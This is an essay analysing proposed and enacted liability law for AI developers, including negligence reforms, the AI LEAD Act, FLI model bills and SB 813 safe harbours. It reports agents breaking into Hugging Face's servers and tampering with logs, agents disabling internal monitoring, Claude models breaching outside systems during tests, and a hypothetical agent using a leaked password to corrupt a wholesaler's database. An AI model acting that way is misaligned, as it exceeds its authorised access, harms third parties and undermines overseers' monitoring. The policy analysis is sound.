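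Ramakrishnan would have judges change negligence law in two ways, the first of which is to widen the duty of care. Developers would owe compensation for economic or emotional injury when a model does something closely analogous to serious human wrongdoing. Breaking into a company's servers is plainly analogous, so Hugging Face could recover its costs without arguing that its data was property. An ordinary mistake, such as a poor restaurant recommendation that ruins a business dinner, would not qualify. This limit keeps the duty from covering all commercial activity, but it leaves open how far down the chain of Hugging Face's customers the duty would extend.

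The second change is a malfunction doctrine, borrowed from product liability. If a new car's brakes fail on the drive home from the dealer, a jury may infer a defect even though the driver can't identify the faulty part. Ramakrishnan would apply similar reasoning to a model that does something closely analogous to a crime or an intentional tort, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. The victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. The developer could still argue that it had taken reasonable care, so the doctrine would not impose strict liability.

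Letting a jury infer fault from the malfunction itself would help most where the developer holds all the evidence. Hugging Face's lawyers could get the case to a jury without knowing how OpenAI built its sandbox. But the inference depends on the assumption that careful developers' models rarely malfunction. That assumption holds for the brakes on new cars, which seldom fail unless somebody made a mistake. If every leading lab has had agents break out of tests, perhaps careful labs have such accidents too, and a malfunction is weaker evidence of fault. That would still be a weak excuse for the break-in, because a developer that can't predict what its agents will do can cut their connection to the internet.

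### Whether liability discourages looking for risks

Ramakrishnan doesn't think these repairs would be enough. The threat of lawsuits may discourage developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, and society depends heavily on developers to find those risks. Ramakrishnan concludes that liability by itself is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse", and that some form of regulation before harm occurs is urgent.

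In the base example, suppose the developer doesn't know about the danger and a $5 million study would reveal it. If courts excuse honest ignorance, a developer that skips the study owes nothing. One that does the study must then spend another $40 million on the precaution or face $200 million in expected damages, so doing the study leaves it $45 million worse off. Negligence law is meant to prevent this by judging the developer on what it should have known, but the victim then has to prove what the skipped study would have found.

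Strict liability gives better results here. The developer owes damages whether or not it knew, so spending $45 million on the study and the precaution saves it $100 million. It would still have a reason to keep the results private, because a written record can help a victim prove that this model caused the harm. Ramakrishnan therefore lists perverse incentives about evidence and transparency among the problems of strict liability too.

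California's lawsuit offers some support for the theory. To show that the attack was foreseeable, Bonta cites OpenAI's own warnings, over nearly a decade, about AI-powered cyberattacks. He also cites the company's report that agents inside OpenAI had been able to disable monitoring, and its research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. A lawyer at another lab would conclude that publishing such material could help a future plaintiff. Bonta also alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. By mid-October the company had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Bonta says it admitted more than 80 losses of control to his office. The difference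 is large, though the two counts may use different definitions.

There is also evidence that liability does not strongly deter candour, since OpenAI kept publishing after legal action had begun. It announced the break-in within about a week of the period it later gave METR to examine, let outsiders question its account, and apparently redacted little that mattered to their conclusions. It published the report about disabled monitoring in October, after LASST had sued and Bonta had served his subpoena. The research on supervision came out about a month later.

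OpenAI had other reasons to talk about the attack, though. It could not have kept it secret, because Hugging Face had caught the intruders, and it badly needed to look trustworthy. Its openness also had limits, because OpenAI chose which seven days the investigators' report covers.

This supports a weaker claim than Ramakrishnan's. Liability seems to discourage complete disclosure, but no one has shown that it stops labs from running tests. That would be hard to show, because a test that a lawyer talked a company out of leaves no trace. A company might also hide an accident from a regulator that could fine it, which is why American aviation officials generally waive penalties for pilots who promptly report their own unintentional violations. But a regulator can order a study and read the results before the company has anything to hide.

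### Break-ins that nobody traces

A negligence rule, however well designed, cannot help a victim who never finds out what happened. Hugging Face noticed its intruders because it was watching for attacks, and it used AI to analyse what they had done. By contrast, the Australian government did not hear until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

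Anthropic's experience suggests that a victim's ability to sue depends heavily on the developer's willingness to disclose what happened. Between July 30 and September 9, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. A victim who knew this would have a good negligence case, since connecting a hacking test to the internet by mistake is an ordinary human error. But an organisation that only found an intruder in its logs would have had little reason to suspect an AI company's test.

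Those cases were also relatively easy to reconstruct, because Anthropic found no attempt by the models to conceal what they had done, whereas the agents at OpenAI tried to tamper with logs. METR has documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies and wants outsiders to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Victims may not know about many of these incidents, and so may never sue. The European Union requires developers to report serious incidents to a regulator whether or not anyone sues.

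Undetected harm weakens deterrence, even when each obstacle to a successful claim looks modest. Suppose that victims notice seven in ten break-ins, trace seven in ten of those to the right developer, and win six in ten of the resulting cases. About 30% of valid claims then succeed. In the base example, a $40 million precaution prevents $100 million of expected harm. If courts award damages only for accidents the precaution would have prevented, taking it would save the developer $100 million in expected damages if every valid claim succeeded. At a 30% success rate it saves $30 million, which is less than the precaution costs, so the developer saves money by leaving it out.

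The developer has less incentive to invest if the precaution is monitoring, because good logs also help victims prove their cases. Suppose that under strict liability better monitoring halves the expected harm, from $200 million to $100 million, but doubles the share of claims that succeed, from 30% to 60%. The developer's expected damages are $60 million either way, so it would gain nothing from the $40 million it spent to make the public safer.

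## Federal bills that would make developers liable for their models

Hugging Face would have trouble recovering its costs under existing law, because nobody at OpenAI seems to have intended the break-in and courts rarely make careless people pay for a stranger's purely financial losses. Members of Congress have proposed several bills that would change this. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has written two model bills for legislators to copy. None of these proposals has become law. All would let courts make developers pay for harm without requiring an agency to approve models as safe. They differ on how much care, if any, would protect a developer from liability.

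### Reasonable safeguards against hacking

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1, 2026, the day after Hawley's hearing on rogue agents. It would amend the CFAA, the federal hacking law, which requires proof of intent. 葉 (2026) reported in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer would face criminal and civil liability if it knew or should have known that its agent could hack and failed to put reasonable safeguards in place.

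The knowledge requirement would rarely protect a frontier developer. The leading labs test their models' hacking skills and publish many of the results, so they can hardly deny knowing about those skills. Most cases would depend on whether the safeguards were reasonable, as in an ordinary negligence case. For OpenAI, the argument would be about its sandbox and monitoring.

Even so, the amendment would help victims, though it would have to override at least part of the CFAA's bar on suits over negligent software design. The CFAA lets victims recover the cost of responding to an attack and the revenue they lose while their service is down. A company in Hugging Face's position could therefore claim for staff time and investigators' fees without having to persuade a judge that its data was property.

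The criminal side of the bill is harder to defend. Murphy has said executives could go to prison, but American criminal law seldom imprisons people for carelessness alone. It usually requires at least recklessness, meaning the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Two days before the announcement, Hawley had described a bill about reckless design and deployment, according to Roll Call. A recklessness standard requires much less care from developers than a "should have known" standard. A developer that never considered whether its agents might escape has been careless but probably not reckless, so a recklessness rule would reward developers for not checking for that risk.

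The bill is also too narrow to help the family of a teenager harmed by a chatbot or the victims of a biological weapon built using a model.

### AI systems as products

Hawley and Dick Durbin, a Democratic senator from Illinois, had introduced a much broader bill a year earlier. The U.S. Senate's *AI LEAD Act* (2025) would classify AI systems as products, settling a question on which courts have disagreed. It has no minimum for computing power or revenue. Its definition of an AI system covers almost any software that uses statistical or other computational methods to help make predictions or decisions, so it would apply to a small firm's sales-forecasting program as well as to frontier models.

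A victim could win if the developer failed to take reasonable care in designing the system or in providing instructions and warnings, or if it broke an express promise about what the system would do. A victim could also win if the system was defective and unreasonably dangerous when the developer sold or distributed it, including when the danger arose from misuse that the developer could have foreseen. The developer would be strictly liable for such a defect, even if it had "exercised all possible care".

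The bill makes negligent design fairly hard to prove. The victim must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger, unless the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". A frontier model may have no known safer design, which was Gabriel Weil's objection to SB 1047. The strict liability ground does not mention an alternative design, so most victims would probably rely on it. But the bill does not define "defective". Courts often decide whether a product's design is defective by comparing it with a safer one, and if they did the same here, strict liability would be much like negligence.

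Other provisions make the victim's case easier. The definition of "design" includes unexpected skills and behaviour, so a developer could not avoid liability by pointing out that it never meant its agent to hack. If an accident was of a kind that defects ordinarily cause, a jury could infer a defect without identifying it, much as Ramakrishnan proposes for negligence. A system that broke a product safety rule would be defective with respect to the risks the rule addressed. Obeying the rule would count in the developer's favour but would not settle the case.

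In a claim about warnings, the victim would have to prove that the developer knew of the risk or should have foreseen it. Developers would not have to warn about dangers that are obvious to an ordinary user, but courts would presume that no danger is obvious to a user under 18. Durbin and Hawley wrote the bill with chatbots and children in mind, and its findings mention teenagers who died after using a chatbot.

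The AI LEAD Act covers financial and reputational losses as well as injury, property damage and emotional distress. That would remove the main obstacle to a claim by Hugging Face, but the company might still not be allowed to sue. The bill lets attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals sue. Its definition of a "person" includes companies and lists individuals separately, so "individual" seems to exclude companies. However, the bill's headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and a judge might let companies sue on that basis. Congress could also fix the problem by changing a word.

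The bill might also not cover harm from unreleased models. Its tests for a defect apply to the system at the time of sale or distribution, and one of the models that attacked Hugging Face had not been sold or distributed.

Victims could sue within four years of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause. The bill sets no cap on damages. It lets the US attorney general seek civil penalties but doesn't specify an amount. State law would still apply unless it conflicted with the bill, and states could adopt stronger protections.

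The bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after it became law, even if the harm happened earlier. *New federal legislation proposes product liability standards for AI systems*, an analysis by the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, warns that this could be unfair and raise constitutional concerns about due process. The economic case for it is also weak, because making a developer pay for a past accident compensates the victim but comes too late to make the developer take more care to prevent it.

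The Future of Life Institute's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, written for state legislatures, takes a similar approach. It would declare frontier models products and their developers manufacturers, and leave most of the rest to each state's existing product liability law. It covers only models that can work in at least two areas of human thought and could cause death, serious harm or major disruption to infrastructure if nobody controlled them.

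To decide whether a model was defective, a court would consider whether a person could have understood what it was doing and stopped it in time. A stop button would not protect the developer from liability if nobody could realistically press it before the damage was done. The court would also consider how well the developer had tested the model, protected it from theft and monitored its use. These factors mostly concern the developer's behaviour, so the result would again be close to a standard of reasonable care. But as in Learned Hand's ruling on the tugs, a developer could follow its industry's best practice and still lose.

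The most useful part of the model bill may be its rule on evidence, which would require developers to keep logs, test results and incident reports for six years after release. If a developer could not produce them, the court could assume they would have hurt its case. This partly answers Ramakrishnan's worry that liability discourages developers from studying their own models. A developer that skipped the $5 million safety study in the earlier example would have no results for a victim to use, but a court could count their absence against it.

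### Liability for careful developers

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft bill on October 7, 2026 called the CLAIM Act, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct. It would make developers responsible for harm by AI agents even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reported that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. The SAFE AI Act, a broader draft bill, would similarly make developers liable for unintended actions against third parties and would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

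Giving strangers more protection than customers makes sense because a customer can refuse to buy a risky agent, pay less for it or limit what it may do. A company whose network the agent attacks has no such choice and often won't know the agent exists until the attack. Under a rule like Trahan's, that company would still have to prove that the agent caused its loss, but it would not have to find out how the developer trained or tested the model.

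The Future of Life Institute's other model bill keeps strict liability for disasters. According to the institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), this liability would apply if a frontier model trained with more than 10^26 operations killed at least 100 people, seriously injured at least 500, did $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupted critical infrastructure. Victims could sue individually or as a class, attorneys general could seek civil penalties, and the time limit would be six years from the discovery of the injury. The institute compares frontier AI to blasting and storing explosives, which remain dangerous even when done carefully.

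The thresholds might lead developers to put too much effort into keeping accidents just below them. Suppose a careful developer can choose between two safeguards that cost the same. The first would reduce the damage from an accident from $1.1 billion to $900 million, and the second would reduce it from $3 billion to $1.5 billion. The first would save the developer the whole $1.1 billion, because the accident would fall below the threshold and a careful developer would owe nothing for negligence. The second would save it $1.5 billion, although it would prevent more than seven times as much damage.

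The bill would count harm from a single event or total harm over any 12 months. The 12-month total would stop a developer from escaping strict liability because its model's $1 billion of damage was spread over a thousand small accidents. But the victim of an early accident might not know for months whether strict liability applied, since that would depend on how much harm the model caused other people.

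### An agent that breaks into a supplier's network

A hypothetical case shows how far the proposals differ. A furniture retailer rents an agent from a large AI developer and tells it to find cheaper suppliers. The agent reaches a wholesaler's login page, finds a leaked password online and uses it to enter the wholesaler's network. It copies price lists and corrupts the order database. The wholesaler spends $1 million on investigators and repairs and loses $2 million in sales. The retailer had followed the developer's instructions and had no reason to expect a break-in. The developer had tested the agent and given it safeguards as good as any rival's.

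Under the AI Agent Accountability Act, the developer plainly should have known that its agent could hack, so the wholesaler's claim would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable. If a court found that they were, the developer would owe nothing. The retailer, which ran the agent, would not be liable either, because an operator is liable only if it knows that the agent will recklessly cause damage, and the retailer did not know that. The wholesaler would then bear the $3 million loss itself.

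Under the AI LEAD Act, the wholesaler could argue that a better agent would have asked for permission before using a password that nobody had given it. If such a check was practical, it was a reasonable alternative design. The wholesaler could also argue that an agent doesn't normally break into a supplier's network unless the agent is defective. The wholesaler's claim against the developer would be strong, provided that a company can sue under the Act. The retailer used the agent as the developer intended, so the court would dismiss the case against the retailer as long as the developer was in court and able to pay.

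The institute's product bill would let the wholesaler sue both companies, but it does not define which losses count. Many states do not allow product liability claims for purely financial loss, so the wholesaler might have to show that corrupting its database damaged its property. If it showed this and the model was defective, each company whose conduct contributed would be liable for the whole loss. The wholesaler could collect $3 million from the developer, which could then ask the retailer for a share if the retailer had been partly at fault.

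| Proposal | Who can bring a case | Harm covered | Does a careful developer pay? | Who else may pay | Who pays the wholesaler? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Attorneys general and victims | Hacking | No | An operator that knew its agent would recklessly cause damage | Nobody, if the safeguards were reasonable |
| AI LEAD Act | Attorneys general and individuals | Injury, property damage, emotional distress, financial and reputational loss | Yes, if the system was defective | A user that misused or transformed the system, or whose developer cannot pay | The developer, if companies can sue |
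| Future of Life Institute product bill | Anyone with a claim under state product liability law | Whatever that law compensates | Yes, if the model was defective | Distributors and users that contributed to the harm | The developer, if the model was defective and the loss counts |
| CLAIM Act (draft) | Third parties | Harm by AI agents | Yes | The draft is aimed at developers | The developer |
| Future of Life Institute strict liability bill | Attorneys general and victims | Catastrophes | Yes | Other developers of the same model | Nobody, because the loss is too small |

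Only Trahan's draft would clearly compensate the wholesaler. The institute's strict liability bill would not apply to this break-in unless the same model had done enough other damage within a year, and the same is probably true of the break-in at Hugging Face. The bill preserves claims under other laws, so the wholesaler could still try suing for negligence or product liability.

### Dividing the blame between developer and user

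The retailer in this example did nothing wrong, but real cases will often be less clear, because a model's behaviour depends on both its developer's training and the instructions and permissions a user gives it. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, told Eastland that the law has not settled whether developers must secure their models against contributing to harm, or whether users share responsibility for their instructions.

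On economic grounds, the cost of a harm should fall on whoever can prevent it most cheaply. The developer is usually better placed to stop an agent from using stolen passwords, since it can train the model and test it on thousands of login pages that might elicit this behavior. The user is better placed to decide whether the agent needs access to the payment system. Both may need to act, and a rule that makes only one of them pay gives the other too little reason to be careful.

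Suppose the retailer could have an employee approve each login, at a cost of $1,000 a year, and this would cut the expected harm to other companies by $5,000. If the developer always pays for that harm, the retailer saves $1,000 by leaving the agent unsupervised. The developer could correct this by charging at least $1,000 more for unsupervised use or by building the approval step into the product. It has a reason to do so, because it would otherwise bear the extra $5,000 of expected harm.

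Developers could also write contracts that make careless customers repay them, but several of the proposals restrict this. The AI LEAD Act would make contract terms unenforceable if they unreasonably limit the developer's liability. The institute's two bills would void any promise by another company to cover a frontier developer's liability. The institute argues that developers use such terms to push the cost onto small businesses that can do little to test or repair the underlying model. That argument is fair for a retailer with ten employees, but the ban would also protect a bank that connects an agent to its payment system against the developer's advice, for which the argument is less convincing.

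The institute's strict liability bill goes further and exempts users and distributors. Its product bill instead lets a victim collect the full amount from any company that contributed to the harm. This protects the victim if the developer is bankrupt, but it could leave a small user paying for a disaster that was mostly the developer's fault. The user could seek repayment from the developer, but would recover little if the developer were bankrupt.

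Blame is easier to assign when a user intends harm. According to 葉, Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial security company, described at Hawley's hearing a model that had guided an attacker into a water utility's control network and tried more than 2,800 attacks on its passwords. Under the AI LEAD Act, the attacker would be liable as if he had developed the model. The developer might also be liable, because the bill covers defects that make a system dangerous under foreseeable misuse. Criminals can rarely afford to pay for the damage to a water utility, so in practice the utility would sue the developer.

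Open-weight models make the division even harder because their developers cannot monitor users, charge more for risky uses or withdraw copies that people have downloaded. The AI LEAD Act has no special rule for them. It excuses a developer from strict liability for harm caused solely by a "substantial modification", but only if the change altered the system's purpose or function and the developer had neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated it. People routinely strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so a developer would struggle to argue that it could not reasonably have anticipated this.

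The institute's product bill reaches the same result explicitly. A developer could not blame a modification that it knew or should have known its release would enable, and it would have to prove any other modification. The strict liability bill would make the developer responsible for foreseeable catastrophes involving its open-weight model, or any model derived from it, for five years after release. That limit gives the developer some certainty and probably reduces the public's protection only slightly, because far more capable models are likely to be available by then.

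These rules might lead some companies to stop releasing their models' weights, because a company could owe damages for a free model that earns it nothing. None of the liability proposals would ban open-weight models. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, have urged policymakers not to impose a ban, arguing that such models improve transparency and help defenders. Amodei doubts that the benefits outweigh the dangers.

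Foreign developers are a further difficulty. Mindgard, a British security company, got around the safeguards of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and obtained dangerous information about cyberattacks and biological weapons. An American victim might find it very hard to collect damages from such a company. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint an agent in the United States to receive legal papers. If a developer refused, the attorney general could ask a court to stop it from offering its system there, but the order would not remove copies that Americans had already downloaded.

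The bill therefore lets a victim sue the user in place of a developer that is bankrupt or beyond the court's reach. If the furniture retailer had used a free Chinese model, it could owe the wholesaler everything the developer would have owed, even though it followed the instructions. This gives American businesses a reason to buy from developers that can pay damages. It also gives large American developers an advantage over foreign and open-weight competitors, even if the American models are no safer.

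### Should developers pay without fault?

The main dispute over these bills is whether a developer that took reasonable care should still have to pay. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asks whether negligence is adequate if AI agents still put outsiders at risk when used carefully. Weil argues that courts will struggle in negligence cases to decide what reasonable care requires of a frontier developer, and that developers should pay for the harm they cause others.

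In the base example, this difficulty could remove a developer's financial reason to be careful. Suppose juries find 30% of the developers that skipped the $40 million precaution at fault, and mistakenly blame 20% of those that took it. Skipping the precaution then costs a developer $60 million in expected damages (30% of $200 million). Taking it also costs $60 million, made up of $40 million for the precaution and an expected $20 million in mistaken awards. Under strict liability, taking the precaution would leave the developer $60 million better off than skipping it, and no jury would have to assess how careful it had been.

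Negligence liability can work even if courts are imperfect, though. If juries blamed 60% of careless developers instead of 30%, skipping the precaution would cost the developer $120 million, so it would take the precaution. Weil's argument is strongest where experts themselves disagree, such as over whether a test for deception means anything. It is much weaker for mistakes any jury could understand, such as connecting a hacking test to the internet.

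Under strict liability, courts would still have to decide whether a model caused the harm, which can be harder than judging the developer's care. If a criminal used a chatbot and three textbooks to plan an attack, a jury would have to decide whether he would have succeeded with the textbooks alone. Weil could answer that victims already have to prove causation under negligence, so strict liability at least removes the need to prove that the developer was careless.

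Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, seems to see merit in both approaches. Roll Call reported that he told Hawley's hearing the common law was "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles of liability to new situations, but also encouraged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. These positions are compatible because judges can develop negligence law themselves but would probably leave legislatures to extend strict liability.

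Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who writes about AI policy, thinks it is too early to rely heavily on liability. There are some good reasons to wait. Courts have few precedents on autonomous agents, and no one has the long record of accidents that insurers normally use to set prices. The first cases may also be unusual. A rule that judges develop for a teenager's conversations with a chatbot might be a poor fit for an agent that attacks a hospital, and later courts might follow it anyway.

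Supporters of liability can reply that victims will bear the losses in the meantime. The furniture wholesaler would lose $3 million whether or not the law was mature, and the developer that profits from the agent is better able to absorb the loss. Delay would also deprive courts of the cases they learn from. Frazier's objection has more force against relying on liability for catastrophes, since courts cannot refine their approach over many accidents if even one is intolerable. But that is a better reason to add regulation than to exempt developers from liability.

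Critics at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies, warn that such liability would reduce American innovation. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) similarly warns that the AI LEAD Act would set back American AI and the economy. Andreessen Horowitz has a financial interest in the outcome, but Ramakrishnan's point that developers collect only part of their models' benefits gives the argument a sound economic basis.

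The bill's sponsors start from the opposite problem, that without liability "society is left to pay the costs of companies' decisions," according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager* on the AI LEAD Act. If a model has large benefits that its developer isn't paid for, a government could also reward the developer directly. In the earlier example, a grant equal to the medical researchers' $80 million benefit would turn the developer's $50 million loss under strict liability into a $30 million profit, and the developer would still pay for accidents.

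Relaxing liability is a cruder way to encourage innovation than giving grants, because it helps dangerous projects most. Suppose that two models bring equal benefits to researchers, but even with reasonable care, one has an expected harm of $100 million and the other $10 million. A negligence rule saves the developer of the more dangerous model ten times as much. But officials awarding grants would have to estimate the benefits, and they would probably do it badly. They might also favour companies with good lobbyists.

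The concern that liability would reduce innovation is most convincing for small companies and ordinary software. A lawsuit is expensive even for a defendant that wins, and the AI LEAD Act would expose a start-up with a sales forecasting program to the same kinds of claims as OpenAI. A minimum size, like those in the state disclosure laws, would solve much of this problem. The institute's strict liability bill effectively has one, because few companies can afford to train a model with 10^26 operations.

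Liability for catastrophes deters small companies less, because they can't pay more than they own. If a developer with assets of $50 million has a 0.1% chance of causing a $100 billion disaster, the expected harm is $100 million, but the developer's expected damages are only $50,000. Neither strict liability nor negligence liability would change its plans much. Weil would add compulsory insurance and punitive damages to deal with such cases.

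Negligence liability can also discourage innovation, because a developer doesn't know in advance which precautions a jury will accept. A cautious company might delay a useful model for months, or pay for tests that its own engineers think are worthless, to look better in court. Strict liability would remove that incentive, but it would make the company pay for accidents that nobody knew how to prevent.

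## Safe harbours: protection from lawsuits in exchange for audits

A safe harbour could spare developers from guessing which precautions a jury will accept. In the fullest version, a developer meets the standards of a government-approved private body and lets that body audit it. In return, the law bars some lawsuits against the developer or makes them harder to win. Companies that stay outside the scheme remain fully exposed to lawsuits, which gives them a reason to accept supervision voluntarily. California enacted a law that grew out of this idea in September 2026, after legislators had removed the protection from lawsuits.

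### Ball's market in private regulators

Dean Ball set out a detailed version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, which sponsored the California bill and hoped to become one of the approved bodies, though he presented the views as his own. He drew heavily on a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in which licensed private regulators compete for companies' business.

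Under Ball's plan, a legislature first creates a commission to license the private bodies. A federal commission would include officials such as the director of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, and outsiders appointed by the President and Congress. It would check that each applicant has the necessary technical and legal skills and is independent of the AI industry. It could investigate licensed bodies, and would audit them periodically before renewing their licences. Ball would deny the commission broad power to write rules, because he worries about political interference.

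Each licensed body publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer chooses a body, applies for certification and undergoes an annual audit. Ball favours supervising companies rather than individual models, because developers update their models almost weekly and a company's internal practices matter too.

A certified developer is immune from tort claims over harm that other people cause by misusing its models. If a customer used such a model to write a computer worm, the owner of a ruined machine could not sue the developer for negligence. She could still sue the customer, but she would collect damages only if she could find him and he could pay.

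A certified developer can still be sued over its own use of its models. More than a year before the Hugging Face break-in, Ball gave the example of an OpenAI model that escapes a secure test and starts defrauding strangers, and he thought OpenAI should probably be liable. Hugging Face could therefore sue OpenAI even if OpenAI held a certificate. Certification also doesn't block claims under statutes such as consumer protection laws, so it would not have stopped California's case under its Unfair Competition Law.

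The case of the furniture retailer's agent, which broke into a wholesaler's network while looking for cheaper suppliers, is harder to classify. The retailer had followed the developer's instructions, so it hadn't misused the agent, and the wholesaler should be able to sue. But the developer might argue that giving an agent so much freedom was misuse. A statute would have to define "misuse" carefully.

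A developer that behaves recklessly, deceitfully or with gross negligence loses the immunity. The private body can also withdraw it from a developer that doesn't meet the standards. If the body is negligent, for instance by ignoring violations, the commission can revoke its licence, and every developer the body certified then loses immunity.

### Why Ball would bar misuse claims

Ball mainly argues that AI will be a platform technology like electricity or the telephone. A fraudster's victims cannot sue the phone company, although a power company may have to pay if a badly maintained line starts a fire. He imagines a world of apes in which somebody finds a spring whose water gives drinkers human intelligence. If the owner were liable for everything drinkers later did with their intelligence, nobody could afford to sell the water. Ball doubts that foreseeability could limit a developer's liability,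 because almost any harm is a foreseeable use of intelligence.

But negligence law has another limit, because a developer owes damages only if it failed to take a precaution that was worth its cost. The comparison with the phone company is also flawed because a developer has more control. It can train its model to refuse dangerous requests and can often monitor how customers use it, whereas a phone company can't build wires that block fraudulent calls. Ball himself points out that many of the protected industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. That supports trading immunity for supervision, but the supervision has to be good.

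Ball's practical complaints about lawsuits are stronger. Victims tend to sue the richest defendant instead of the one most at fault. His example is Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up sold using models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If a business that used Manus harmed somebody, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm. And because most cases settle or fail early, a few juries with no expertise might set the first real safety standards, in whichever cases happened to reach trial.

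### How SB 813 lost its shield

State Senator Jerry McNerney, a Democrat, introduced SB 813 in February 2025. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) analysed a version that went well beyond Ball's proposal. The attorney general would have approved the private bodies, and certification would have been a defence to any claim for injury or property damage except one for intentional misconduct. The defence covered more than misuse, and it protected businesses that used a certified model as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts its cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not sue the company or the developer.

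McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. The committee then approved the bill 10 to 0, but it stalled in the Senate Appropriations Committee that May, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). The successive digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the bill no longer included the presumption when McNerney revived it in January 2026.

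Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to publish criteria by January 1, 2028 for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers don't have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A companion law, AB 1405, requires the agency to set up a register of AI auditors by 2029 and bars unregistered people from doing audits needed for compliance with state law, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported both laws. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate Californian auditing regime.

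### Protection without an auditor

Two other bills offer developers protection in exchange for publishing documents, with no private body to check them.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (RISE Act) in June 2025. It would make a developer immune from liability for a product's errors when a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, uses the product to serve a client. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a description of the product's training data, tests and limitations, and the instructions that shape its behaviour, including those that users can't normally see. It could redact only trade secrets that have nothing to do with safety. The developer would lose immunity for reckless or wilful misconduct, or if the harm was caused by its failure to update the documents within 30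 days of a new version or the discovery of a serious new fault.

Lummis said the bill did not grant blanket immunity, because professionals would remain responsible for their advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, 2025). But doctors are responsible only for carelessness, so if a program misses a tumour that a careful doctor relying on it would also have missed, the patient could recover nothing from the doctor or the developer. The bill would hardly affect catastrophic risks, since a criminal who builds a computer worm isn't a professional serving a client. PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025* lists the bill as still before the Senate Commerce Committee.

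Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* that OpenAI backed, would shield frontier developers from liability for "critical harms" unless they caused them intentionally or recklessly. The bill defines these harms much as New York's 2025 bill did, with thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion of property damage. To qualify, a developer would have to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a summary of its risk assessments. These conditions would not apply if the developer expected no material difference in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

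OpenAI argued that this approach reduced serious risks while letting people and businesses use the technology. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported that Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that when companies engage in highly dangerous activities, the law doesn't usually limit their liability to harm they cause intentionally or recklessly.

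Strangely, the threshold also means that a developer whose carelessness helped somebody kill 99 people with a biological weapon could owe damages for every death, but would owe nothing if the weapon killed 100. Ball suggested the option of doing the opposite, by weakening or ending the protection once damage passed a level such as $500 million. The best defence of the Illinois threshold is that many developers couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe anyway, though a company like Google could easily pay $1 billion.

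The bill would also have required little in return, because it treated compliance with another state's similar safety law as compliance with its own rules. Large developers that already followed California's SB 53 might have gained the protection without doing anything new. SB 3444 never got out of committee. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) records that the Senate sent it back to the Assignments Committee on May 22. Two months later, Illinois enacted SB 315, which requires audits and grants no immunity.

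### Three strengths of protection in one case

Suppose an approved body spends a month testing whether a model will help with cyberattacks, then certifies it. Six weeks after release, a researcher tells the developer about a simple prompt that gets round the safeguards. The developer could fix the problem in days but takes two months because its engineers are busy with another product. Meanwhile, a criminal abroad uses the prompt to write malware that destroys $20 million worth of a hospital's equipment. The hospital sues the developer.

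In every version it must prove that the model contributed to the attack and that a prompt repair would have prevented the damage. What it must prove about the developer's conduct varies:

| Protection | Where it appears | What the hospital must prove about the developer | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ordinary negligence law | Failure to take reasonable care | Good chance of winning |
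| Evidence only | SB 813 as enacted | Failure to take reasonable care, after the jury has heard about the audit | Good chance of winning |
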